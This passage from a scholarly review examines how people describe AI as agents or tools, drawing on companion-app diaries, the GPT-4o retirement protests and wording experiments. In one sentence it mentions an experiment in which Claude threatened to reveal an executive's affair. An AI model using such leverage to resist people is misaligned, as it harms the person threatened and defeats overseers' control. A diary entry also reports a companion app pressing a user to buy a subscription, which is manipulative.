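One student wrote that a companion named Jennifer "immediately wanted to build intimacy by sending me voice messages". A later entry said that "my AI's main goal is to make me buy the pro plan" and that she seemed reluctant to go on talking otherwise. Ponton and Mantello describe this as the student withdrawing belief in Jennifer's authenticity. That seems right, but the student hasn't started to describe a tool. A saleswoman who fakes friendliness to sell a subscription is still an agent, and the second remark attributes a goal more explicitly than the first. (The goal was most likely the company's,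 and the student may well have meant that.)

The same student wished that Jennifer would look for interesting information "on her own", which implies that she acts only when directed. Elsewhere the student wrote that she suggests, proposes and wants. The student seems to have thought that Jennifer has aims but no initiative.

Another student, Juan, found the program too agreeable and decided to be a little mean to it. He reported that he was "still reluctant to say something mean to her", although he knew full well that he was talking to a machine. Ponton and Mantello conclude that Juan was beginning to treat the program as an authentic person. His reluctance is interesting because it concerns his conduct as well as his wording. But it could also be habit, since anyone who has spent years being polite in conversation will find it hard to stop when talking to a program.

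A Reddit user who had never taken Replika very seriously told it about his wife's illness, hoping for comfort. He said it was "sympathetic, then dismissive, then forgot I even had a wife". He was angry, and wrote, "I know she's just a bot, but the upset was real."

Ponton and Mantello argue that verbs such as "forgot" make the program a person in practice, even when users say that they believe otherwise. This reads too much into the verbs. "Forgot I had a wife" is much shorter than saying that the program produced text inconsistent with what the user had typed earlier, and he states his belief outright immediately afterward. The passage does show that someone can consider a program "just a bot" and still be hurt by it. An analyst would need both the verbs and the disclaimer to recognize his anger without mistaking his belief.

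Quotation marks are also hard to interpret. Another user writes that she and her Replika are "'married'" and that he "'cares'" for her, but she puts no quotation marks around "uncomfortable" when she reports that he "said he was uncomfortable". The researchers take the missing marks as a sign that she partly accepts the feeling as real. But she is reporting what the program told her, and her report is accurate whether or not the program felt anything.

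Overall, the students kept more distance than the Replika users, who wrote about their companions with grief, loyalty and anger. Possible reasons are that the students were doing coursework for a few weeks, with prompts, while the Replika users had chosen their companions and often relied on them in difficult times. Ponton and Mantello also relate the difference to Japanese and Western culture, although they concede that they can't assume either group's nationality. Ten diaries and two threads are not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

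### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days, then retired it from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. The protests produced an unusual body of text because people had to explain publicly why one program could not simply replace another.

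Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts and replies from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded all of them for ten kinds of dependence on GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, such as companionship, and 13% expressed instrumental dependency, such as relying on it for work. About 6% expressed both, and most posts received none of the ten codes.

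The quotations in the two main categories don't divide into "agent" and "tool". A user whom Lai quotes under instrumental dependency wrote, "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business." "Used" presents GPT-4o as a means, while "partner" compares it to a person. Another user quoted under the same heading demands "to be able to pick who I talk to", with "who" rather than "what". A third accuses GPT-5 of deflecting blame and "daring to make demands", as if it were an insolent colleague. Instrumental dependency describes what people lost when the model went away, and people can lose a colleague's help with work as well as a program's.

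The codebook lists "parasocial bonding", a one-sided emotional connection, under instrumental dependency, but the results give it as an example of relational attachment. The totals also don't match, since 611 posts received at least one code but the figures for the two categories and their overlap account for only 501. Agreement between coders averages 0.93 on Gwet's AC1, which Lai prefers because some codes are very rare, but only about 0.51 on Cohen's kappa. The percentages are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

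The posts reveal more about what people were attached to. One user wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", referring to a character who had emerged in conversations with GPT-4o. Lai explains that this user saw ChatGPT only as the way to reach Rui. An analyst therefore needs to establish what a metaphor describes, because the same person might regard the app as a tool, the model as something like a body and Rui as a friend. A coder who records all three as "the AI" will find contradictions that the user never expressed.

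People who grieved for a model as they would for a friend still generally directed their complaints at the company or its chief executive. One post asks others not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". The writer speaks of the model as something that could be wronged, but blames the company. Others addressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, directly, as in "This feels cruel, Sam". Of the 598 replies in Lai's collection, 231 went to Altman's account.

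*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects Japanese and English comments on the same switch. A Japanese commenter called the earlier model "a friend of my heart", reported crying all morning, and asked OpenAI to let users choose "the earlier model again". An English commenter said only that performance was uneven. The Japanese comment treats GPT-4o as both a friend and a product option within a few sentences, though asking for the option may have been the only way to get the friend back.

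*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". "Robotic" is literally a fair description of any chatbot, so it is a complaint only if the speaker expected something else. The complaint is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's manner had seemed warm to the speaker, but weaker evidence that the speaker thought GPT-4o had feelings, because people also call a pianist's playing robotic without doubting that the pianist has a mind.

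The largest study of the protests covers a longer period. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, and had a language model code them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 30.6% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent replacement. (A post could have two reasons.)

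Relational talk appears in 27% of all posts in Lai's study and about 14% of all the posts Wu collected. Wu's figure of 37% is a share of only the posts that give a reason. The two codebooks also differ, so the difference between the studies doesn't mean much.

Wu's most useful result is that 63% of the 2,597 posts citing personalised support or a history of working together also cited trust or the relationship. Attachment and long practical use apparently tend to go together, at least among people who protest. Wu also found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. People who regarded GPT-4o purely as a tool would presumably spend more time looking for a replacement, but they had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag.

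These percentages also need some caution. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that the posts defend, did the coding. Wu's checks are preliminary and cover only the reasons. On 200 posts, a human coder's agreement (kappa) with the majority of five language models was 0.62 for trust and relationships, and 0.52 for personalised support. Wu quotes no posts, to protect users' privacy, so readers can't see whether the writer of a "relational" post treats GPT-4o as an agent or just trusts it, as people trust a car.

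Neither study describes ChatGPT's users in general. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's collection, and the average account in Wu's wrote about ten posts. People who are protesting also have a reason to use strong language. One farewell says "Rest in latent space, my love", which plays on "rest in peace" with a technical term for the numbers inside a model. The writer may have been heartbroken, but clearly knew that GPT-4o was a model.

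### What changes with the setting

The evidence is most solid for differences between platforms, because one researcher has compared two of them using the same procedure. De Haan (2025), in *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, analysed 3.4 million tweets and 23,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and found markedly more anthropomorphic wording in the tweets than in the news articles. Typical verbs were "know", "say" and "think", and gendered pronouns for AI were mostly male. If the procedure counts some harmless uses of "say" as human-like, it presumably does so for both platforms, so the comparison is more reliable than the figure for either platform alone.

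The cause of the difference is less clear. Editors may remove humanising language, or Twitter users may be more willing to see a mind in ChatGPT. Twitter users also often report a conversation they have just had, where "it said" is the natural wording, while journalists report on companies and laws. Differences between news outlets suggest that editorial habits are at least part of the cause. Nguyen and Wischnewski found more mental wording in the New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP than in other outlets, but no significant difference between regions of the world.

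Douglas (2026), in *Anthropomorphism, Sentiment, and AI Hype on Reddit*, compared conversations about coding, writing and media in communities devoted to language models. Anthropomorphism differed significantly among the three uses, as did its relationship with negative feeling and with hype. This is a good reason not to pool posts about different uses. If a community talks more about code one year and more about stories the next, its average level of anthropomorphism could change even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. The differences Douglas found are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may be small, because with many posts even a small difference can be statistically significant.

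Only the comparison of student diaries with Replika threads shows wording that varies with the user's relationship to the program, and the direction of cause is uncertain. People who want company choose programs designed to speak like partners, and then describe them as partners. To find out whether closeness changes the wording, researchers would have to follow users from their first week, before they feel close to the program.

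Change over time is the hardest thing to establish. Heaton and colleagues infer growing trust from the appearance of "confirm" among the top verbs of February and March 2023, but the verb follows "ChatGPT" in only 34 clauses. In January, Twitter users wrote about ChatGPT passing exams, and in February about a subscription, because those topics were in the news. Posts under #keep4o likewise peaked around each of OpenAI's decisions. Wording can therefore change from one month to the next because of events, and it may also change because different people are posting. Following the same accounts for a year or two would remove at least the second problem.

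The studies so far deal mostly with chatbots and companions. Douglas's conversations about coding come closest to the language people use for coding agents, which edit files and run commands with little supervision. Researchers have hardly begun to study personal agents, which send emails and make purchases for their users. Both kinds of agent will complicate the analysis, because a user who says "it deleted my tests" or "it booked the wrong hotel" may be literally describing something that nobody told the program to do. Agent construals would then become more common even if users' ideas about AI stayed the same. To tell a change in ideas from a change in products, researchers would need to compare users' descriptions with the program's own record of its actions.

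## Experiments that vary the wording

In ordinary posts, wording varies with the topic, the platform and the writer, so its effect is hard to isolate. In experiments, researchers isolate it by writing two versions of a text about the same events, giving each to a random group of people, and asking both groups the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording made the difference. The best-known experiments of this kind were not about AI.

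### A candle and a crime wave

The psychologists Fausey and Boroditsky had people read about an accident at a table. In one version, Mrs Smith reached for a napkin and "toppled the candle". In the other, she reached for it and "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, report that readers of the first version blamed Mrs Smith more and held her liable for more money. Tonković and colleagues found the same effect in a preregistered replication in 2022.

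This is good evidence that construal can affect blame, but it applies only partly to AI. The candle sentences differ in whether they name a doer, while sentences about AI often differ in which of two parties they name as the doer. Petersen and Almor give two example sentences about a cancer scanner. In the first, doctors saved lives by using Scan AI, and in the second, Scan AI saved lives by enabling doctors. The candle experiment doesn't show whether the second sentence would lead readers to shift credit from the doctors to the scanner.

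Other experiments changed the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or a literal virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. The researchers then gave other people a short report that called crime in the fictitious city of Addison either a beast or a virus. Most readers favoured enforcement, such as more police, especially if they had read about a beast. They seemed to use the metaphor's correspondences to reason about crime.

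The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, which suggests that it works by guiding how people read the rest of the report. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers found the effect again when people chose from a list of measures. Very few participants thought the metaphor had played an important part in their choice.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that a single word could do this. They pointed out that the rest of the report had metaphors that fit both a beast and a virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". They therefore wrote versions without these metaphors and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the report.

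They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever word the report used, including "problem". The first three experiments had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one. It is therefore hard to blame the lack of an effect on too few participants.

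Thibodeau and Boroditsky returned to the question in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) and found that opinion on crime had shifted, but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. The effect may well be real, but it seems to depend on the exact text and on what people already think. Calling crime a beast sometimes changes readers' views of policing, but calling ChatGPT an employee may not change their views of ChatGPT.

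### The Dr. A.I. experiment

Petersen and Almor ran their own experiment with students at the University of South Carolina. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program from a company called Health A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice ended up in hospital, and one died. Both versions of the story reported these events, but they described the program differently:

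| Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|
| Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice | Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" accurate advice |
| it used "what it knew" about users | it used "the company's data" about users |
| it "made an error when it recommended" the cure | the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

The students then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the program, the company and the patients were, and their own experience with AI. Of 157 students, 35 didn't finish or couldn't recall the key details, which left 122.

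The wording made almost no difference to the average blame rating for the program, which was 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. But Petersen and Almor report that the effect of the wording depended on students' experience with AI (interaction p = 0.032). Students with little experience blamed the program more after the agent version, while those with more experience tended the other way, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Petersen and Almor had predicted that the wording would affect inexperienced students more. Their explanation is that people with no clear idea of how AI works adopt whatever idea the wording suggests.

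Petersen and Almor also report that students blamed the company less after the agent version, but the paper's own figures make this finding doubtful. The company's mean rating was slightly higher after the agent version (72.1) than after the instrument version (69.3). The test statistics for the wording (−2.01) and for its interaction with experience (2.42) also have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows, yet the paper describes an effect that gets stronger. If the finding does hold, companies would have a motive to write that their product "made an error". Petersen and Almor note that some companies have already denied legal responsibility for what their AI told people.

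Students disagreed widely about how much to blame the program, and their most common ratings were 0, 50 and 100. Because the ratings were so spread out and the two versions had only 57 and 65 students, the true difference in average blame for the program could be as much as about 12 points in either direction. The experiment therefore can't rule out an average effect of wording. The interaction is also weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the researchers analysed three ratings, and a common correction for three tests requires a p-value below about 0.017.

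Experience is also hard to interpret here because the median student rated their own at 10 out of 100, so the "experienced" students were mostly just less inexperienced. Students also gave this rating after reading the story, which could have influenced it. The clearer result is that students with more experience blamed the program less, whatever the wording. Mean blame was about 60 in the least experienced quarter of students and 34 in the most experienced.

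Even a solid effect would be hard to interpret, because the two stories differ in more than who does what. The agent version describes the program as trying and knowing, and only that version calls the recommendation an error. The instrument version barely presents the program as a tool, since "generated by Dr A.I." still names it as the doer. A better test would change one thing at a time, for example by comparing "Dr. A.I. recommended the cure" with "the company used Dr. A.I. to recommend the cure".

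Petersen and Almor describe a related study in which Kopp and colleagues told factory workers either that a robot named Paul "waits patiently" during the lunch break or that the robot UR-5 "is switched to idle mode". The workers who read about Paul saw the robot as more human-like. Technology students in a later study showed no such difference, which fits the idea that experience makes people less susceptible to such wording, but the two studies used somewhat different methods. Together with the Dr. A.I. result, these findings are a good reason to run a much larger experiment, but they are not enough to conclude that agent construals shift blame.

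### Longer texts and more readers

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Hou, Hao, Park and Linzen, reports a much larger experiment on reading about AI. Between January and May 2026, the researchers had 815 Americans without a background in computer science answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles explained either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers edited each set into an anthropomorphic and a non-anthropomorphic version. In the anthropomorphic version, for example, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

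Some edits also changed an agent construal into a tool construal. In one version, recommendation systems "make predictions" about what people will buy, while in the other, "companies use" them to make predictions. The experiment therefore tests humanising verbs and agent construals together.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, such as how people ranked the user, the developer and the AI for responsibility when something went wrong. They analysed the changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means that the results were seven times as probable if wording made no difference as if it made a difference of roughly the size the researchers had specified. They treat factors below 3 as inconclusive, between 3 and 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence. The table gives the factors in favour of no effect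 for five outcomes.

| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility for harm | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Developer's responsibility for harm | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| AI matching human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

When both technologies were analysed together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. None of the 12 Bayes factors reached 10, so the evidence for no effect is moderate. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven outcomes. These did not include blame for the AI, which is the outcome most like the one in the Dr. A.I. experiment.

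These factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers specified. On the five-point questions, they allowed for effects that would typically be 0.3 or 0.4 of a point, which is a lot to expect from a change of wording. A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and their view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 of a point. The researchers were therefore comparing the hypothesis of no effect with one in which a few humanising verbs change people's views about as much as several pages of warnings.

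When Hou and colleagues halve the specified effects, the number of separate results with at least moderate evidence for no effect falls from 17 of 26 to 5 across the two technologies. The evidence against small effects is therefore much weaker than the evidence against large ones. They describe their results as generally consistent across these settings, which is true in that no result becomes moderate evidence for an effect.

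People who read about language models became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.13 of a point whether or not the wording was anthropomorphic. For recommendation systems, the change was 0.10 with anthropomorphic wording and 0.05 without it. Any effect of the wording on this opinion after one reading is probably tiny.

The paper has appeared in two versions under different titles, and their conclusions differ mostly in tone. One calls the immediate effects "negligible", while the other calls them "modest" at most and puts more emphasis on the possibility that years of such language could change opinions. The second conclusion is closer to what the Bayes factors support.

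Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, once before the reading and once after. GPT-5.4 counted the anthropomorphic phrases in each description. In a check of 100 descriptions, people agreed with 94% of the phrases GPT-5.4 had marked, and it had found 92% of the phrases they marked themselves.

People who read the warnings used more anthropomorphic phrases afterwards. The paper reports strong evidence for this, but one version prints the Bayes factor as 2,671 and the other as 2.671. A factor of 2,671 would be overwhelming evidence, while 2.671 would be inconclusive by the paper's own standard. Participants also described a different conversation the second time, which could explain some of the increase. If the increase is real, it could be due to the content of the articles rather than their style. One article was about an experiment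 in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair, which gives readers a reason to describe chatbots as having plans.

The edited articles had no such clear effect on people's writing. For language models, the Bayes factor was about 18 in favour of no difference between the two wordings, strong evidence that readers didn't pick up the humanising style. For recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive. When the researchers combined the two, the evidence for no difference fell just short of moderate.

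### Trust in products

Critics of anthropomorphic language worry most about its effect on trust. Inie and colleagues tested this effect with 954 people and eight pairs of fictitious products, such as two drones or two language tutors. Each participant saw one product of a pair described in anthropomorphic terms and the other in plainer terms, randomly assigned, and chose which they would trust more. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product described in anthropomorphic terms.

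In the first of the two studies, recommendation systems and personal assistants were an exception. The anthropomorphic wording presented these products as thinking or knowing things, and people chose the product described that way for their own use 363 times out of 642 (57%), which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). For self-driving vehicles, which the wording presented as acting independently, the choices were close to even. This could mean that crediting a product with thought increases trust more than crediting it with action, but it could equally mean that people like intelligence in an assistant and not in a vehicle.

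To guard against that problem, the researchers gave the product pairs different kinds of wording in the second study. They conclude that the combination of product and wording matters more than whether a description is anthropomorphic. Participants often gave reasons that had little to do with style. Some chose the product that could do less damage if it failed, and others chose the one they considered the lesser of two evils. The products were also hypothetical, so the choices show which description appealed to people, not whether anyone would rely on the product.

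### Giving users a metaphor or an interface

People who use a program can compare its description with what it does. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told participants that a travel chatbot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group got no metaphor. Participants then planned a holiday with the chatbot. The "chatbot" was a customer-support worker who didn't know which description the participant had read, so the service differed between groups only by chance.

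The 140 participants in the first study expected less of a chatbot described as a toddler or a teenager, but rated it higher after using it. On a five-point scale, their willingness to go on using the chatbot averaged 4.25 with these two metaphors and 3.42 with the executive and the professional. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to the contrast with what people expected. For example, people are impressed if a chatbot described as a toddler can compare flights from Montreal, but disappointed if one described as a travel professional doesn't know about checked luggage. In a separate study, 80 people who only read the descriptions were much keener to try the chatbot when it was described as an executive or a professional. The same metaphor can therefore attract people to a product and make them like it less once they use it.

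This study is stronger evidence than the crime experiments that a metaphor can matter, because one short label changed how people evaluated an experience they had just had. But all four labels are human roles, so the study doesn't compare tools with agents. The competence a label implied made most of the difference, and labels like "pocket calculator" or "supercomputer" might work the same way.

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, compared the two. They built three writing programs that all used GPT-3.5 to continue a story. Wordsworth had a chat window and a robot icon, Autowrite had menus and sliders, and Magic Quill had one sparkling button. The sliders did nothing, because the programs had to behave alike. Eighteen writers, half of them professionals, each used one program for 15 minutes and then gave an interview.

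Several Autowrite users felt the sliders gave them control, although one noticed that they "didn't really seem to make much difference". Carrera and colleagues also conclude that Wordsworth led people to think of authorship in terms of ideas, as they might with a human collaborator. The support for this is thin, because only six people used Wordsworth and one of the writers quoted in support had used Autowrite, according to the paper's participant list. The paper also reports that non-professionals generally cared more about ideas and professionals more about style, and two of the three Wordsworth users quoted for the conclusion were non-professionals.

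The interviews are more useful as evidence about wording. Autowrite's interface was designed to look like a tool, but some users still talked about it as an agent. One wanted to see "what the AI was going to do". Another worried that such a program "has sort of done my thinking for me". Three users talked about "prompting" it, a word they had presumably learned from chatbots.

### Effects on readers and evidence about speakers

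Most of these experiments measure how wording affects the people who read it, but discourse analysts need to know what it reveals about the person who produced it. Petersen and Almor quote a Google announcement that Gemini can "understand, explain and generate high-quality code". Any effect this has on readers would not show what the writer believed, since the writer may have thought that Gemini understands code or may just have been marketing the product. Wording can also reveal a belief without affecting readers.

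So the weak effects in Hou and colleagues' experiment don't count against metaphor analysis, and a strong effect of the Dr. A.I. story would not have supported it. To infer a belief from a phrase, an analyst needs to know how often people with and without the belief use the phrase.

Suppose that 20 of 100 programmers believe that Claude has aims of its own, and that 18 of them say things like "Claude wanted to rewrite the whole file". If 40 of the other 80 say it too, perhaps because it is a common idiom, then only 18 of the 58 people who use the phrase hold the belief, or 31%. If just 4 of the other 80 say it, the figure is 18 of 22, or 82%. The phrase could have the same effect on readers in both cases, so an analyst cannot use an experiment on readers to find out which case is real.

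A few of the results do concern speakers. Khadpe and colleagues used a program that sorts vocabulary into 82 categories to compare the words participants typed to the chatbot, and found no significant differences between groups who had read different metaphors for it. Participants who had read a warm metaphor, such as the toddler or the professional, did write more (101 words on average, against 82). So people with quite different opinions of the chatbot used much the same kinds of words with it, and an analyst who had only the transcripts could easily have missed the difference in opinion. But the participants were talking to the chatbot about flights, and their words might have differed more if somebody had asked them to describe it.

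The older adults in Chin and colleagues' study tended to choose different human comparisons for the formal and informal versions of their assistant. Participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment also wrote their own descriptions. In both studies, though, the researchers varied what people heard or read, which could have changed the descriptions without changing what people believed the program to be.

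A more direct experiment would try to change participants' beliefs about the assistant without changing the vocabulary they are given. Researchers could show everyone the same recording of an assistant reorganising a folder of files. They could tell half the participants that a person had specified every step in advance, and the other half that the assistant had chosen the steps itself, using the same neutral verbs in both explanations. Participants would then describe the recording to someone who hadn't seen it, and coders who didn't know which explanation each participant had heard would mark where the descriptions treated the assistant as a tool or as an agent. The researchers would also have to ask participants afterwards whether they had accepted the explanation, since some surely wouldn't.

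If the second group used many more agent construals, the wording would be evidence of at least one belief, that the assistant acts without direction. The experiment would not cover beliefs about feelings or responsibility, which would need separate explanations. The size of the difference would also matter. If 70% of the second group and 60% of the first said "it decided to move the photos", a large study could detect the difference, but an analyst who heard one person say it would learn very little about what that person believes.

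## Why the same words can fit a tool or an agent

Suppose a traveller says of a booking assistant, "It thinks I like getting up at four." The traveller may believe that the assistant has a mind. But someone who sees the assistant as a tool could say the same thing because it is an ordinary way to talk about machines, a quick way to predict which flights will come up next, or a joke. An analyst can often check which reason applies, though usually not from the sentence alone.

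### Idioms

People write "this paper argues" and say "the thermostat thinks it's cold" without believing that papers or thermostats have minds. These are idioms that people learn along with the rest of the language.

Low (1999), in *This paper thinks …*, examined the limits of such wording. Low taught academic writing to university students and had come across a book chapter that included the sentence "This paper doesn't know the answer to that question" and went on to describe what the paper thought. To Low, papers clearly can't think, know or accept anything, but "arguing" was a grey area. Low asked some teachers how they would react to such wording in students' work. Belkhir (2021), in *Personification in EFL learners' academic writing*, reports that most of them objected to "this essay thinks" but accepted "this essay argues".

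Both expressions are examples of AN ESSAY IS A PERSON, so an analyst who records only the conceptual metaphor would treat them alike. But the teachers who accepted "argues" did so because they were used to the phrase, not because they thought essays have opinions.

Belkhir searched six master's dissertations by Algerian students of English for 21 verbs and found 907 personifications in about 145,000 words. The most common verb was "show", as in "The findings show", which Belkhir classes as RESULTS ARE PERSONS. This is a reasonable application of MIP, but nobody would conclude that these students think results are people. Phrases like "ChatGPT says" and "AI needs data" are equally weak evidence of how people conceive AI.

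McGlone (2007), in *What is the explanatory value of a conceptual metaphor?*, objects more generally that metaphor analysts argue in a circle. They infer that people think of theories as buildings from the fact that people say theories have shaky foundations, then explain that way of speaking by saying that people think of theories as buildings. McGlone would accept that people think this way only with evidence from outside language, such as differences in how they reason about theories when they aren't using words.

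McGlone also discusses Murphy's strong and weak versions of the claim. In the strong version, people have no separate idea of a theory and understand it entirely through buildings, so they should occasionally expect a theory to have a stairwell or a sprinkler system. Similarly, a user who understood ChatGPT entirely as an employee should sometimes wonder when it takes its holidays. In the weak version, people do have a separate idea of the thing, but years of hearing the same metaphor have shaped that idea. The weak version could well be true of AI, but an analyst can't confirm it just by collecting more examples of the metaphor.

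Analysts can also be too confident in their own readings. McGlone describes experiments in which Keysar and Bly taught people unfamiliar idioms such as "the goose hangs high". Some people read it in a story where it seemed to mean success, and others in one where it seemed to mean failure. Afterwards, both groups doubted that anyone would take it the opposite way. Both meanings are easy to justify, since being high up suggests happiness and a hanging goose is dead. An analyst who has traced "it refused" to AN AI ASSISTANT IS AN EMPLOYEE may similarly find the link obvious, although banks and horses also refuse things. To guard against this, a second coder can list possible sources before seeing the first coder's choice.

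In *Conventional language*, Keysar and colleagues (2000) timed readers to test whether stock phrases bring their source to mind. In one of their stories, Stan and Jake argue whenever they meet. One version used stock phrases (Jake "shoots down" Stan's arguments), and another used new ones (Stan "launching his verbal grenades"). Both ended with "Sirens wail every time they meet", which is easier to understand for a reader who already has war in mind. People read this sentence faster after the version with new phrases. They found no evidence that readers use a mapping to understand conventional expressions, but some evidence that readers use one for new expressions.

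Thibodeau and Durgin (2007), in *Productive figurative communication*, suspected that the stories themselves had caused the earlier result. When they repeated the experiment with the original materials and 36 students, they got much the same result, but the students also thought that the last sentence followed much better from the stories with new metaphors (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than from those with stock phrases (3.4). One story, for example, ended with "This place is a casino". The version with new metaphors began "Life is a gambling game", while the one with stock phrases began "Life is risky", which prepares readers much less well for that ending.

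Thibodeau and Durgin then wrote better-matched stories and tested 63 other students. This time, students took about 1.9 seconds to read the last sentence after either kind of metaphor, and 2.1 seconds after a story without metaphors. In a further experiment with 72 students, the story's metaphors helped only when they matched the one in the last sentence. For instance, talk of letting off steam should help readers with "my boiler would burst", but not with "my claws would come out".

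So stock phrases may well be less dead as metaphors than Keysar and colleagues concluded. Gibbs (2011), in *Evaluating Conceptual Metaphor Theory*, goes further and argues that most metaphorical language comes from existing patterns of metaphorical thought. A 2013 blog post, *The Steen-Gibbs-McGlone debate in Discourse Processes (2011)*, quotes his view that clichés such as "stay the course" "reflect active schemes of metaphorical thought".

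This is the best reply to the charge that idioms are meaningless habits, but it doesn't help much in working out what users believe about AI. A reader can connect anger with steam without believing that angry people contain boiling water. Thibodeau and Durgin don't endorse Lakoff and Johnson's strong claims either. They suggest that families of metaphors survive because a speaker can convey a lot by building on a comparison the listener already knows. Users could describe AI as an employee for the same reason, whatever they believe about it.

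Analysts can compare how often the same speakers use a verb for an AI assistant and for a spreadsheet or satnav, and treat only the difference as possible evidence of how they think about AI. This is a better approach than counting only deliberate metaphors, which some theorists propose. Gibbs rejects that proposal as a step backwards and says that the experimental evidence contradicts it. It also has a drawback for research on AI, because people who choose a metaphor deliberately are often trying to be funny.

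### A formula that would "screw you"

In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set A level grades, which decide university places. The algorithm combined teachers' assessments with each school's past results, and about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the grades after four days.

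In *The algorithm will screw you*, Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) analysed 18,239 tweets about this grading algorithm. The study is a useful control case for their later one on ChatGPT, because both use van Leeuwen's categories to look at who does what in tweets. The grading algorithm was a statistical procedure that nobody could talk to and that never called itself "I".

Twitter users wrote that the grading algorithm was "going to screw you", that it had "caused today's chaos" and that it had "failed" somebody's daughter. One called it a "racist, discriminatory and downright evil algorithm". Another wrote that moderating grades "was the job of the algorithm". Heaton and colleagues conclude that users mostly presented the algorithm as an active agent, implying that it could make decisions independently and shifting blame onto it.

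People's descriptions of a chatbot as an agent can't by themselves show that they think of it differently from a formula. If we can infer beliefs from wording this way, people readily see even a grading formula as a social actor, so it's unremarkable that they see ChatGPT as one. If we can't, their wording doesn't show that they see ChatGPT as a social actor either.

The tweets give reason to doubt the inference. The user who wrote that the algorithm "caused today's chaos" added that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired a centre for data ethics. The algorithm is the cause in that sentence, but the writer was presumably angry with Taylor. Other users named an owner, as in "their rigged algorithm" or "clever boris' algorithm". When the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" on 26 August, the user who posted the day's most popular tweet asked who had set its parameters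 and answered "ministers!"

A metaphor analyst can fairly reply that the method works better if it covers the whole message, including the owners and officials the writer mentions. Heaton and colleagues do some of this. They note, for example, that a phrase like "their algorithm" makes it unclear who is to blame, because it presents the algorithm as acting but somebody else as owning it. They also found that, towards the end of the period, more tweets presented Ofqual and the government as responsible.

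The study can't show whether people use agent construals more often for ChatGPT than for the algorithm. Heaton and colleagues support their conclusion with examples and word associations rather than the share of clauses that were active. Because every search term included "algorithm", they missed tweets that blamed ministers without using the word. People were also furious about the grades, so they probably used stronger language than they would about a chatbot on an ordinary day.

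### Predicting a machine by its "beliefs"

It makes sense to say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold, but not that an essay "thinks", probably because the remark about the thermostat helps people predict that the heating will come on. An essay doesn't do anything that people need to predict.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. We treat a thing as if it were rational, work out what it should believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Dennett's example of a chess program. It is usually much easier to predict the next move by saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen than by working through its code.

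The traveller who says "It thinks I like getting up at four" can likewise predict more departures at dawn, and can try to prevent them by telling the assistant that they would rather sleep. The prediction would be just as good if the assistant merely sorted flights by how often the traveller had booked similar ones.

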